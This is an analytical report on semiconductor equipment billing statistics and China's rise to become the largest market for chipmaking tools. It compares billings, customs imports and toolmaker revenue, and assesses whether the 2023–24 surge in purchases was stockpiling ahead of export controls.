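# Semiconductor equipment billing statistics and China's place as the largest market for chipmaking tools

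## What do the billing statistics measure, and what do they leave out?

Semiconductor equipment billing statistics record how much the makers of chipmaking tools invoice each month and which regions the tools go to. The main series, the Worldwide Semiconductor Equipment Market Statistics (WWSEMS), is compiled jointly by two trade associations: SEMI, which represents the global chip industry, and the Semiconductor Equipment Association of Japan (SEAJ). For 2025, SEAJ (2026) reported worldwide billings of $135.1 billion. China accounted for $49.3 billion and was the largest market for the sixth year in a row. People often cite these figures when debating whether export controls on China are working, but what the figures include and omit may differ from what readers expect.

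Chipmaking tools are the machines that make, package and test chips. Most of them work in a fab, a factory that builds up chips layer by layer on thin silicon discs called wafers. Deposition tools coat the wafer with thin films, lithography tools print the circuit pattern with light, and etching tools cut that pattern into the films. Polishing machines flatten the wafer dozens of times during the process. Few companies can build the most difficult of these machines. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that Dutch suppliers (in practice ASML) held 79% of the lithography market in 2024, and that American suppliers held 61% of the market for deposition tools. The big American toolmakers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and the big Japanese one is Tokyo Electron.

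Because so few suppliers in so few countries make these tools, the governments of those countries can influence the whole industry. A country that cannot buy the best tools will struggle to make the most advanced chips, including the processors that train and run AI systems, and it cannot quickly build substitutes. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan have therefore put export controls on some tools, which forbid certain sales abroad or require a licence for them. The American rules aim to keep China from buying or making the leading-edge chips it would need for military advantage, according to *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis*, a study from the Washington think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator. The controls mainly cover tools for advanced nodes, or generations of manufacturing technology, and Chinese fabs can still buy much of the equipment for older,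 "mature" nodes. WWSEMS counts tools that need a licence and tools that don't in the same total, at their invoiced prices.

### How SEMI and SEAJ make the count

Each month the participating toolmakers send their figures to DMA Financial Services, an outside firm that checks the data and passes only summary reports to SEMI. Companies with headquarters in Japan report through SEAJ. Nobody at SEMI sees an individual company's numbers, according to SEMI (2026), and the association never publishes market shares. Competitors would be unlikely to share their sales figures without this confidentiality, but it also prevents outsiders from checking which companies take part.

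It is hard to determine how much of the industry the billing statistics cover. SEAJ said in April 2026 that more than 95 companies report data, but two months later it gave the number as more than 80 in its first-quarter release, *2026年第1四半期販売高は、前年同期比14%増の366億米ドル* (2026). SEMI claims input from over 80% of the industry in its general description of the data programmes, and from over 90% of the world's suppliers on its sales page for the data, *Equipment Market Data Subscription (EMDS)* (2026). It does not explain whether these are shares of companies or of sales, or whether it adds an estimate for the missing companies. If the $135.1 billion for 2025 is a plain sum that covers 80% of sales, the true market was about $169 billion; with 90% coverage, it was about $150 billion. The gap matters less for trends if the companies outside the count grow at the same pace as those inside it, but in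 China they may not.

The full data set covers seven regions (North America, Japan, Europe, Taiwan, Korea, China and the rest of the world) and 22 categories of tool, or "more than 22" in the press releases. Front-end categories cover equipment for processing wafers, for making wafers and masks (the stencils used in lithography), and for fab facilities, while back-end categories cover equipment for packaging and test (SEMI, 2021). The front end is far larger, at $116.9 billion for 2025 in SEMI's *Market Intelligence* (2026).

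The only public parts of that grid are the quarterly and annual totals for each region and the worldwide growth of the main segments. For instance, SEMI (2026) announced that test equipment billings rose 55% in 2025. SEAJ's *World Wide Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturing Statistics (Billings)* is a free series that begins in 2005 and has a separate column for China. Subscribers get the monthly grid six weeks after each month closes. A single-user subscription costs non-members $7,050, and SEMI no longer sells it to investment banks. The free tables therefore show what China spent and how fast test equipment billings grew worldwide, but not what China spent on test equipment or lithography.

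### One tool in three sets of books

Billings are one of three common measures of China's purchases. The other two are customs imports (the value of tools recorded at the border) and the revenue from China that toolmakers disclose in their financial reports. A hypothetical $20 million etching tool shows how the three measures differ.

| Date | What happens | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | A fab in Wuhan orders the tool from a Californian toolmaker | Nowhere in the public statistics |
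| November 2023 | The toolmaker ships it from a plant in Singapore and sends the invoice | Billings: China, November 2023 |
| December 2023 | The tool clears Chinese customs | Customs imports: from Singapore, December 2023 |
| January to March 2024 | Engineers install and adjust it | Nowhere |
| April 2024 | The fab tests the tool and accepts it | Company revenue, unless the toolmaker already booked it at shipment |

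SEMI collected orders as well as billings for WWSEMS from 1997 to 2016, but no longer collects orders. When it dropped them from its parallel North American series, SEMI explained that some participants no longer needed order data for their own analysis. Without order data, the statistics are less useful for studying export controls, because a buyer who fears a ban reacts first by ordering, and the invoice may follow many months later.

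Even the second row is more precise than the public documentation supports. SEMI says companies submit "sales revenues or billings" to its programmes, and the two can fall in different months. It sends the exact definitions only to companies that join, so outsiders cannot tell how a toolmaker should report a price split over several invoices. Under accounting rules, companies record revenue when the buyer takes control of the machine, which may happen at shipment or only at acceptance, depending on the contract.

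Timing alone can move a sale from one year into the next, and the billing and import totals for China do differ. The associations counted billings of $49.55 billion in 2024, up 35% from $36.6 billion in 2023. Silverado's *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* (2025) put customs imports at $49.2 billion in 2024, up 17%, which implies about $42 billion in 2023. The two series were therefore more than $5 billion apart in 2023, and their close match in 2024 is probably partly luck.

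Differences in scope explain some of the difference. Six international customs codes cover mostly chipmaking tools, but some of them also include machines for making solar panels and parts for machines that make flat screens, and some chipmaking tools fall under other codes. Import data include both new and used tools, but exclude tools that Chinese companies build and sell in China.

Company revenue figures differ even more from the billing statistics. Each toolmaker defines its own regions and financial year, and its China figure can include services or products unrelated to chipmaking. According to the notes in *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis*, Silverado's comparison of 2023 revenues had to match a financial year that ended in September 2023 with one that ended in late January 2024. For Lasertec, a Japanese maker of inspection tools, Silverado had to make do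 with sales to "Other Asia".

The gap can be very wide for American companies. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers booked record 2025 revenues* reports that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together booked close to $19 billion of sales in China in their 2025 financial years, while Chinese customs recorded only $2 billion of shipments directly from the United States in 2025. Much of the rest ships from other countries. Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, told Nikkei Asia that China's rising imports from Southeast Asia mainly reflect the factories that American toolmakers are expanding there, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. Even if the three companies supplied all of China's tool imports from Singapore ($5.7 billion) and Malaysia ($3.4 billion), about $8 billion of their revenue would remain unaccounted for. Service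 income, plants in other countries and differences between financial and calendar years could all contribute to that remainder. WWSEMS avoids the question of origin because it sorts sales only by destination.

### What counts as China

All of SEMI's reports use "ship-to" regions, so the nationality of a fab's owner should make no difference. SEAJ's commentary supports this. In its release on 2024, *2024年の世界半導体製造装置販売額は前年比10％増の1,171億ドル* (2025), SEAJ attributed a 16% fall in Taiwan's billings partly to Taiwanese companies shifting investment abroad, which would not have affected a count by ownership. The fabs that Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC run in mainland China therefore count as China, though neither association says so explicitly. As a result, the China figure overstates what Chinese companies buy, by an amount that can't be calculated from the free tables.

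SEMI does not explain on its public pages how it applies the ship-to rule to a tool that goes to a dealer or warehouse in another region before going to China, or whether it counts Hong Kong with China or with the rest of the world. Recording either kind of sale under another region would make the China figure too low.

WWSEMS may leave out used tools, though the evidence is indirect. SEMI wrote in 2021 that China had become the largest market for "new semiconductor equipment", whereas SEMI's *Equipment Related Forecast Definitions* explicitly include refurbished tools in a different product, the World Fab Forecast. Dealers in second-hand machines are also unlikely to report to a programme for toolmakers. If WWSEMS does omit used tools, it understates how much equipment Chinese fabs acquire.

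It is unclear whether billings include spare parts and service. SEMI's published categories are all types of machine, which suggests that both are excluded. In that case, billings understate what Chinese fabs pay toolmakers, which would help explain why toolmakers' reported revenue is higher. But a toolmaker might report parts or upgrades under the machine they belong to. The China figure would then include spending on tools that fabs already own, so it would overstate spending on new capacity.

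The largest uncertainty in dollar terms is whether the statistics include Chinese toolmakers such as NAURA, AMEC and Piotech. Neither association names the companies that report to it, so readers cannot tell. *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase*, by the market research firm Yole Group, estimates that China's "localization rate", roughly the share of its equipment that comes from domestic suppliers, rose from 8% in 2021 to 23.2% in 2025. If WWSEMS missed all of those suppliers' sales, China's true spending would have been about $32 billion in 2021, not $29.6 billion, and about $64 billion in 2025, not $49.3 billion. Spending would then have doubled in four years, while the statistics showed a rise of two thirds.

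That is the upper limit, and there is some reason to think the gap is smaller. An extra $15 billion would raise China's share of the world market in 2025 from 36.5% to nearly 43%, but Yole Group, which does track the Chinese suppliers, puts the share at 34.5% in its *Status of the Wafer Fab Equipment Industry 2026*. This is weak evidence that SEMI captures a good part of the Chinese suppliers' sales, because Yole's figure covers only wafer fab equipment and may use different definitions. Other data do not settle the question. SEMI's figures identify the place of sale but not the seller, and the revenue figures that CSET uses, from the research firm TechInsights, do the reverse.

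### What a regional total cannot show

A perfect count would still leave out most of what a licensing official wants to know, starting with the buyer. House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the product of a congressional investigation into the toolmakers, has findings of a kind that no regional total could yield. Most of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024 came from state-owned enterprises, and ASML sold a majority of its immersion DUV lithography systems to China that year. (DUV stands for deep ultraviolet light; the immersion machines can make fairly advanced chips.)

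WWSEMS has no category for the node either. SEMI's remark that Chinese chipmakers spent in 2025 on mature nodes and "select advanced capacity" is its analysts' reading of the market, not data collected on the form. Many tools can serve more than one node. Billings also don't distinguish a machine in daily use from one not yet unpacked, which matters when judging whether buyers were stockpiling.

Billings also depend on price. The same $50 million might buy one lithography machine or several cheaper tools, and a shift towards more expensive models raises billings even if the number of machines stays the same. Exchange rates affect the totals too, because the associations publish them in dollars. A tool that a Japanese company invoices in yen counts for less when the yen is weak.

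### Billings and forecasts

SEMI also publishes forecasts, which are easy to confuse with the billing count because both come from SEMI and often cover the same year. Twice a year, it forecasts total equipment sales by adding what toolmakers expect to sell to the billings so far, using its World Fab Forecast as a guide for the front end. SEMI builds the World Fab Forecast from individual fab projects. That forecast includes construction costs and is meant to count equipment of any origin, including Chinese tools.

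The forecasts can miss by a lot. In July 2023, SEMI expected sales of $87 billion for that year, according to the list of releases in SEMI's *Equipment Related Articles*, but the later count was $106.3 billion. Even in December 2024, SEMI (2024) forecast $113 billion for that year, and the total was $117.1 billion. The July 2026 forecast was $165.9 billion for the full year. EconoTimes' *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Rise 45% to Record $48.84 Billion* (2026) reported a record third quarter of $48.84 billion, which brought billings for the year to about $126 billion by the end of September. Sales would have to drop sharply in the fourth quarter for the July forecast to be right.

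## When did China become the largest market, and how large is its lead?

China first became the largest market for chipmaking tools in 2020, when its billings rose 39% to $18.72 billion, according to SEMI. Taiwan had led in 2019. China has ranked first in every calendar year since, and SEAJ counts 2025 as its sixth year in a row. People often misdate China's rise to first place to 2023, when its lead grew to $16.66 billion from $1.45 billion in 2022.

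The table below gives billings in billions of dollars. The last column is China's billings minus those of the largest other region, so it is negative for 2019.

| Year | China | World | China's share | Largest other region | China's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 13.45 | 59.75 | 22.5% | Taiwan, 17.12 | −3.67 |
| 2020 | 18.72 | 71.19 | 26.3% | Taiwan, 17.15 | 1.57 |
| 2021 | 29.62 | 102.64 | 28.9% | Korea, 24.98 | 4.64 |
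| 2022 | 28.27 | 107.64 | 26.3% | Taiwan, 26.82 | 1.45 |
| 2023 | 36.60 | 106.25 | 34.4% | Korea, 19.94 | 16.66 |
| 2024 | 49.55 | 117.14 | 42.3% | Korea, 20.47 | 29.08 |
| 2025 | 49.31 | 135.06 | 36.5% | Taiwan, 31.50 | 17.81 |

The billings come from the releases that SEMI and SEAJ publish each April, and the shares and leads are calculated from them. Each release also includes the previous year's figures, so a revision would be easy to spot. China's figures for 2020 to 2024 were all unchanged in the following year's release. For example, SEMI (2022) put China's 2021 billings at $29.62 billion, and SEMI (2023) repeated that number. SEAJ (2024) repeated the 2022 figure of $28.27 billion.

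### A narrow lead until 2023

China became the largest market in 2020 partly because Taiwan's billings grew by only $30 million that year, while China's grew by $5.27 billion. Korea's grew by even more, $6.11 billion, but from a much lower base. In 2021 the whole market grew 44% as chipmakers around the world added capacity during a shortage. China's billings rose 58% that year, only slightly faster than Korea's 55%. In 2022 China's billings fell 5% while Taiwan's rose 8%, which left China ahead of Taiwan by about 5% of China's billings.

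A lead that small is within the uncertainty about what the statistics count. If foreign-owned fabs in mainland China took more than $1.45 billion of the tools counted there in 2022, Chinese-owned fabs bought less than the fabs in Taiwan did. The count may also miss some sales by Chinese toolmakers. Including them would raise China's total, by as much as $2.6 billion in 2021, which is more than its lead in either 2020 or 2022. The ranking for those two years therefore reliably shows where the reporting companies' tools went, but not which country's companies bought the most. China's leads since 2023 are much larger, so neither problem is likely to reverse them.

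The quarterly figures show how often first place changed hands. Taiwan was ahead in the third quarter of 2021, by $7.33 billion to $7.27 billion, according to the comparison column in SEMI's November 2022 release. It was ahead again in three of the five quarters from the start of 2022 to March 2023, which SEMI's September 2022 release and its June 2023 release complete:

| Quarter | China ($bn) | Taiwan ($bn) | Ahead |
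|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2022 | 7.57 | 4.88 | China |
| Q2 2022 | 6.56 | 6.68 | Taiwan |
| Q3 2022 | 7.78 | 7.28 | China |
| Q4 2022 | 6.36 | 7.98 | Taiwan |
| Q1 2023 | 5.86 | 6.93 | Taiwan |

China ranked first in 2022 only because of its lead in the first quarter. From April to December, Taiwan was ahead by $21.94 billion to $20.70 billion. Over the twelve months to March 2023, Taiwan's lead was wider, at $28.87 billion to $26.56 billion. If the associations counted years from April to March, as many Japanese companies do, Taiwan would have been the largest market in that year, breaking China's run in first place since 2020.

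China's unbroken run as the largest market is shorter when counted by quarter. SEAJ (2026) counted the first quarter of 2026 as the twelfth in a row, so the run began in the second quarter of 2023. This may be why 2023 is commonly given as the year China became the largest market. China's billings rose abruptly that year, from $5.86 billion in the first quarter to an average of $10.25 billion over the other three, an increase of 75%.

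### How much of the rise in share came from China's own growth?

China's share of the world market rose from 26.3% in 2022 to 42.3% in 2024, both because its own billings grew by $21.28 billion and because those of all other regions combined fell from $79.37 billion to $67.59 billion.

To separate the two effects, suppose that China grew as it did but that the rest of the world stayed at its 2022 level:

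- Actual share in 2022: 28.27 ÷ (28.27 + 79.37) = 26.3%
- Share with China at its 2024 level and the rest at its 2022 level: 49.55 ÷ (49.55 + 79.37) = 38.4%
- Actual share in 2024: 49.55 ÷ (49.55 + 67.59) = 42.3%

China's growth alone raises its share by 12.2 percentage points, about three quarters of the total rise, and lower billings elsewhere add the other 3.9. The split depends a little on which change is counted first. If the fall elsewhere is counted first, China's growth accounts for 12.8 points, or four fifths of the rise.

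When the same calculation is done for each year separately, lower billings in other regions account for more than a third of the rise in China's share in 2023, but only about a tenth in 2024. Billings outside China fell by 12% in 2023, so the jump in China's share that year exaggerates the growth in its purchases.

Taiwan accounts for most of that decline. Its billings fell by $10.26 billion between 2022 and 2024, compared with a net fall of $11.78 billion for all regions outside China. SEMI (2025) attributed Taiwan's drop in 2024 to weaker demand for new capacity, and SEAJ also cited Taiwanese companies' investment abroad. Some of the spending may therefore have moved to North America, where billings rose 31% between 2022 and 2024, the only increase outside China. SEMI (2024) attributed much of the 2023 increase there to the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises new fabs in the US. Korea's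 billings fell 7% in 2023, when memory makers faced weak demand and excess stocks, and partly recovered in 2024.

### Why did the share fall in 2025?

China's share fell by almost six points in 2025, to 36.5%, although its billings fell by only $0.24 billion, or 0.5%. If its billings had stayed flat, its share would still have fallen to 36.6%.

China's share fell because billings rose sharply in Taiwan and Korea. They rose 90% in Taiwan, to $31.50 billion, and 26% in Korea, to $25.75 billion. Together the two added $20.2 billion, more than the world market's total growth of $17.9 billion, because billings fell in North America and Europe. If Taiwan and Korea had stayed at their 2024 levels and billings in all other regions had been as reported, China's share would have risen slightly, to 42.9%.

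Both associations link this growth to demand for AI chips. Taiwan's chipmakers were adding capacity for advanced logic chips, which include AI processors, and SEAJ noted that Taiwan passed Korea to rank second for the first time in three years. Korea's spending went into memory. SEMI singled out DRAM, the working memory of computers, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips that let AI processors fetch data faster. The regional tables don't list AI spending separately, so the link is the associations' interpretation, but it fits what the two places make. TSMC produces most of the world's leading AI processors in Taiwan, and Samsung and SK hynix are the largest makers of HBM.

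Part of Taiwan's 90% increase was a recovery from a poor year. Its 2025 billings were only 17% above their 2022 level, while China's were 74% above. China's share was still ten percentage points higher than in 2022, and its lead of $17.81 billion was larger than in any year except 2024.

China's share of world billings fluctuated during 2025 rather than falling steadily. In the third quarter, its billings were about $14.6 billion, or about 43% of the world total of $33.66 billion, and SEMI (2025) noted a notable rise in shipments to China. By the fourth quarter, the share was back to 36%.

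### The lead narrows again in 2026

China remained the largest market in the first half of 2026, but Taiwan came close in the second quarter. According to SEAJ's first-quarter table, China had $10.99 billion in billings, 7% more than a year earlier, and Korea was second with $8.93 billion. *한국 반도체 장비 매출 1년 새 54% 급증* (박, 2026), an article on the Korean news site iNews24, reported SEMI's second-quarter figures of $11.91 billion for China and $10.89 billion for Taiwan.

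The table shows these quarters alongside those of 2025, in billions of dollars. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the annual totals and the published growth rates.

| Quarter | China | Taiwan | Korea | World | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 10.26 | 7.09 | 7.69 | 32.05 | 32% |
| Q2 2025 | about 11.3 | about 8.8 | 5.91 | about 33.1 | about 34% |
| Q3 2025 | about 14.6 | about 8.2 | about 5.1 | 33.66 | about 43% |
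| Q4 2025 | 13.13 | 7.44 | 7.08 | 36.27 | 36% |
| Q1 2026 | 10.99 | 8.77 | 8.93 | 36.55 | 30% |
| Q2 2026 | 11.91 | 10.89 | 9.08 | 40.53 | 29% |

Quarterly billings are uneven because a few large deliveries can fall on either side of a quarter's end, so comparing a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier is safer than comparing it with the previous one. China's second-quarter billings still grew 5% from a year earlier, but Taiwan's grew 24% and Korea's 54%. 박 attributed Korea's rise to Samsung and SK hynix expanding their output of HBM and other advanced DRAM. China's share for the first half of the year was 29.7%, down from about 33% in the first half of 2025.

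China's lead in the second quarter was only $1.02 billion, or 9% of its billings. That is smaller in dollars than its lead over Taiwan for all of 2022.

EconoTimes gives no regional breakdown for the record third quarter, and the world total of $48.84 billion isn't enough to tell whether China stayed ahead. Worldwide billings rose by $8.31 billion from the previous quarter, and Taiwan would have overtaken China if its billings had grown by about $1 billion more than China's. If every region had grown at the same rate, China would have reached about $14.4 billion and Taiwan about $13.1 billion. To return to its 2025 share of 36.5%, China would have needed $17.8 billion, well above its billings in any quarter of that year.

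Halfway through 2026, China led Taiwan by $3.24 billion for the year. In July, SEMI forecast that China would remain the largest market through 2028, with slower growth in 2026 after several years of high spending. That forecast came before SEMI published the second-quarter figures, in which Taiwan nearly matched China.

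## Was the surge of 2023 and 2024 stockpiling?

Some of the surge was stockpiling. Chinese buyers very probably hurried to import Dutch lithography machines in late 2023, before exports of some models had to stop. Buyers who bring purchases forward should buy less later, but China's billings in 2025 were almost as high as in 2024. New fabs therefore probably explain more of the growth than stockpiling, although fear of export controls may have led chipmakers to build some of those fabs sooner.

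### What counts as stockpiling?

"Stockpiling" can refer to several different decisions, each of which would leave different evidence. A fab might take delivery of a machine earlier than planned, for example in 2023 instead of 2025. Imports of the tools covered by an export control would then peak before the control took effect and fall below their usual level afterwards.

A company might instead store tools unused, as insurance against a ban. Imports would look much the same, so evidence of stockpiling, such as warehouse stocks or machines still uninstalled months after delivery, would have to come from the companies themselves.

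A chipmaker might also build a fab sooner than planned, to fill it with tools while it could still buy them. Those tools would be in use, so the stockpiling would appear as production capacity that arrived ahead of earlier plans or ahead of demand for chips.

Evidence of idle tools is scarce. In early 2023, Pan's *Chinese chip firms stockpile equipment ahead of US-Japan-Netherlands agreement* quoted an unnamed source who said that a major Beijing-based equipment company had "filled several large warehouses" with materials and components. Another source, who bought Japanese products for Chinese customers, said some companies were ordering more components and equipment than their production plans required. Pan added that there was little hard data. The Beijing company makes tools and was storing parts for them, so its stockpile is weak evidence that fabs left finished machines uninstalled.

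### How much warning did buyers get?

Buyers can stockpile ahead of a control only if they expect it. The table lists the main controls on tools in the order they took effect.

| Announced | In force | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | 7 October 2022 | US: tools for advanced fabs in China |
| 23 May 2023 | 23 July 2023 | Japan: licences for advanced tools, whatever the destination |
| 8 March 2023 | 1 September 2023 | Netherlands: licences for some advanced tools |
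| 17 October 2023 | 17 November 2023 | US: more lithography, etching and deposition tools |
| 6 September 2024 | 7 September 2024 | Netherlands: licences for more DUV machines |
| 2 December 2024 | 2 December 2024, parts from 31 December | US: more foreign-made tools, more Chinese companies |
| 15 January 2025 | 1 April 2025 | Netherlands: more tools, including some for measuring and inspection |
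| 8 September 2025 | 15 November 2025 | EU: a common list that takes in many tools the Dutch already controlled |

The first US rules came without warning. The tool restrictions took effect on the day they were released, according to *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), an announcement by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes US export controls. They applied to fabs making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, or the denser kinds of memory. The agency would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned fabs and decide case by case for foreign-owned ones.

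Japan gave two months' notice of its export controls, according to ministry documents translated by CSIS, a Washington think tank, in *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. The Dutch government gave nearly six months' notice. It told parliament of its plans in March 2023 and published the order on 30 June, according to its *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023).

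Dutch deliveries could continue after 1 September. TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, reported that ASML believed its existing licences let it keep delivering until the end of 2023. DutchNews' *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024) gives 1 January 2024 as the start of a formal ban on sending China two immersion models, which cost €80 million to €90 million each. By then the government had revoked part of the licence for those models, affecting a "small number of customers", according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024).

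The later controls left buyers less time. The United States gave a month's notice before its October 2023 update took effect (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). The Dutch government gave a day's notice of its September 2024 extension (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024). Under the extension, ASML would apply to the Dutch government instead of the American one for export licenses for two older immersion models, so the rules changed less than it might seem (ASML, *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement*, 2024).

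In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended US export controls to more tools that foreign companies make with American technology. Companies had until 31 December to comply with some parts, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Semiconductor Production* (2024). Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) reports that the same package added 140 organisations to the Entity List, which restricts sales to named buyers.

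The changes to export controls in 2025 were smaller. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) amended and clarified the December rule. The Dutch extension in April applied to a small part of the affected companies' products and left existing licences valid, according to the explanatory note in the *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp*, published in the government gazette (Staatscourant, 2025). In November, part of the Dutch control list moved to the EU list. The *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Staatscourant, 2025) describes the range of controlled products as essentially unchanged. Buyers could still expect further changes, and in April 2026 ASML (2026) said its sales forecast allowed for possible outcomes of "ongoing discussions around export controls".

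TechNode reports that a tool usually arrives six months to a year after it is ordered. Only the Dutch controls of 2023 gave buyers time to order a tool after the announcement and still receive it, since almost ten months passed between the announcement on 8 March and the end of the year. Under the other controls, buyers who waited for the announcement could do little more than ask for faster delivery of tools already on order.

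### What did China import before and after the controls?

China's imports fell after the first US rules and rose steeply from the second half of 2023. Pan reports that China imported 4,789 machines in December 2022, 35.3% fewer than a year earlier. Mobile World Live, citing Bloomberg, gives customs totals for January to July of three years, and Tsui (2024), in *China races to buy chip-making equipment as US cracks down on exports*, gives almost $40 billion for all of 2023, up 14%. If both sources count the same tools, subtraction gives the other months:

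| Period | Imports ($bn) | Average per month ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| January–July 2022 | 21.6 | 3.1 |
| August–December 2022 | about 13.5 | 2.7 |
| January–July 2023 | 18.0 | 2.6 |
| August–December 2023 | about 22 | 4.4 |
| January–July 2024 | 25.9 | 3.7 |

Imports in the first seven months of 2024 were 44% higher than a year earlier, an increase Mobile World Live presents as stockpiling. That comparison overstates the growth because early 2023 was a low point. Compared with the same months of 2022, imports were only 20% higher. They rose more sharply in the last five months of 2023, to about 60% above their level a year earlier.

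According to TechNode's account of an analysis by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, China's imports of chipmaking tools rose 93% from a year earlier in the third quarter of 2023, to 63.4 billion yuan ($8.75 billion). This figure apparently covers a narrower set of tools than the table does. Imports of lithography equipment nearly quadrupled, and imports from the Netherlands rose more than sixfold. The Dutch share of the total was about 30%, twice its level in the third quarter of 2021, while the American share had fallen from 17% to 9%.

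Full-year data also show a large increase in imports from the Netherlands. Hsiao, in *China imports over 400 lithography machines from the Netherlands*, reports that China's imports of chipmaking tools, excluding those for making wafers and displays, rose by $8.7 billion in 2023 to $27.4 billion. More than half of that increase came from the Netherlands, where imports rose from $2.56 billion to $7.24 billion. The number of Dutch machines grew only from 186 to 244, but their average value more than doubled, from about $14 million to nearly $30 million. At the 2022 average, 244 machines would have cost $3.4 billion. Chinese buyers had moved to more expensive models, which Hsiao takes to be the relatively high-end DUV machines.

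The timing of these imports also fits stockpiling. Asia Business Daily's *Due to US export restrictions, China stockpiles semiconductor equipment* cites a congressional report that put imports from the Netherlands at $3.2 billion for January to August 2023, up 96%. If that figure and Hsiao's cover the same tools, about $4 billion arrived in the last four months of the year, more than in the previous eight. ASML was then delivering under licences that were about to expire. If buyers were stockpiling, imports of these controlled tools should have peaked just before the Netherlands stopped supplying them.

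The pattern is less clear for other countries. Imports from Japan grew fastest in July and December 2023, according to Hsiao. The July growth fits the timing of Japan's export controls, which took effect on the 23rd, but no Japanese control was due around December. December's growth rates are also measured against a weak December 2022, which helps explain why China's total imports of these tools rose 190% in value that month. Direct imports from the US fell slightly over the year, from $2.97 billion to $2.85 billion. Buyers may still have hurried to get American tools, because American toolmakers also ship from Southeast Asia.

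October 2023 is a doubtful example of stockpiling, though people often cite it. China imported $4.3 billion of tools that month, up from $2.4 billion a year earlier, and Cao, in *China sees surge in value of semiconductor-manufacturing equipment orders*, attributes this to stockpiling ahead of the latest US rules. Those rules came out on 17 October, but tools have a lead time of at least six months, so fabs must have ordered most of October's deliveries by April. They may have feared new controls in general, but they could not have been reacting to the October rules when they ordered.

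### Old orders and new fabs

Given the lead times, the Dutch machines that arrived between July and September 2023 were ordered roughly between July 2022 and March 2023, mostly before the Dutch announcement. TechNode suggests that Chinese companies ordered heavily in 2022 because they expected a ban. That is plausible for orders placed after the US rules of October 2022, but some earlier orders may have been ordinary purchases.

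A different explanation for when the machines arrived is ASML's backlog. During the chip shortage, toolmakers had more orders than they could fill, and Chinese customers waited along with everyone else. When chipmakers elsewhere delayed their deliveries in 2023, ASML could send machines to China instead. Billings outside China did fall that year. If this explanation is right, the rush of late 2023 was partly ASML filling old orders, though that doesn't explain why Chinese companies placed them.

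If the surge was stockpiling, it should have faded as the old orders ran out. The table shows China's share of ASML's sales in the quarters for which the outlets below report the company's figures. The 2022 figure comes from Asia Business Daily, the 2023 figures from TechNode, and the 2024 figures from Mobile World Live and ICTbusiness' *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China*. Later figures come from The Edge Singapore, Caixin Global's *ASML's China Sales Slump as Export Curbs Bite* (2026) and TrendForce.

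| Quarter | China's share of ASML's sales |
|---|---|
| Q3 2022 | 14% |
| Q1 2023 | 8% |
| Q2 2023 | 24% |
| Q3 2023 | 46% |
| Q2 2024 | 49% |
| Q3 2024 | 47% |
| Q2 2025 | 27% |
| Q3 2025 | 42% |
| Q4 2025 | 36% |
| Q1 2026 | 19% |
| Q2 2026 | 14% |

China still took almost half of ASML's sales in the third quarter of 2024, about two years after the first US rules. Orders left over from the shortage are a good explanation for 2023 but a poor one for late 2024. They also don't explain why toolmakers that don't sell lithography machines sold so much more to China. Between the second quarters of 2023 and 2024, China's share rose from 26% to 39% at Lam Research and from 39.3% to 50% at Tokyo Electron, according to Mobile World Live.

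Building fabs would produce such a broad increase, because a new fab needs every kind of tool. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, raised its capital spending by 30% to $2.3 billion in the second quarter of 2024. In December 2024 SEMI said "resilient spending in mature nodes" was supporting the world market. The export controls don't cover most mature-node equipment. The House committee found that the toolmakers' main Chinese customers were state-owned companies, which may keep building when private ones would wait for demand.

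However, state-backed expansion and stockpiling can overlap, because a chipmaker that expects governments to extend the controls to mature nodes has a reason to build its mature fabs early. Estimating how many fabs China built early would require comparing what its chipmakers built with what they had planned before October 2022. The label "mature" is also not fully reliable. According to the congressional report that Asia Business Daily cites, a Chinese company could import a tool by saying it was for an older production line, and officials would find it hard to check later.

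### Did purchases fall afterwards?

SEMI has twice forecast a fall in equipment sales to China that did not happen as expected. In December 2024, it predicted a contraction in 2025 "following significant investments over the past three years", but China's billings barely fell that year. A year later, SEMI (2025) predicted that sales to China would "gradually decline from 2026". In the first half of 2026, billings were about 6% higher than a year earlier.

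If the surge had been mainly a single round of early purchases, 2025 should have been much weaker. New controls complicate the test, because they give buyers a reason to bring forward the next year's purchases too. Take a fab that plans to spend $10 million a year on tools and brings forward $5 million from the following year whenever it expects a new control:

| Spending ($m) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
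|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never expects a control | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Expects one in year 1 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Expects one in each of years 1 to 3 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

Repeated fears of new controls postpone the gap to year 4. The steady figures for 2025 are therefore consistent with stockpiling, because governments kept tightening the rules in late 2024 and 2025 and were still discussing them in 2026.

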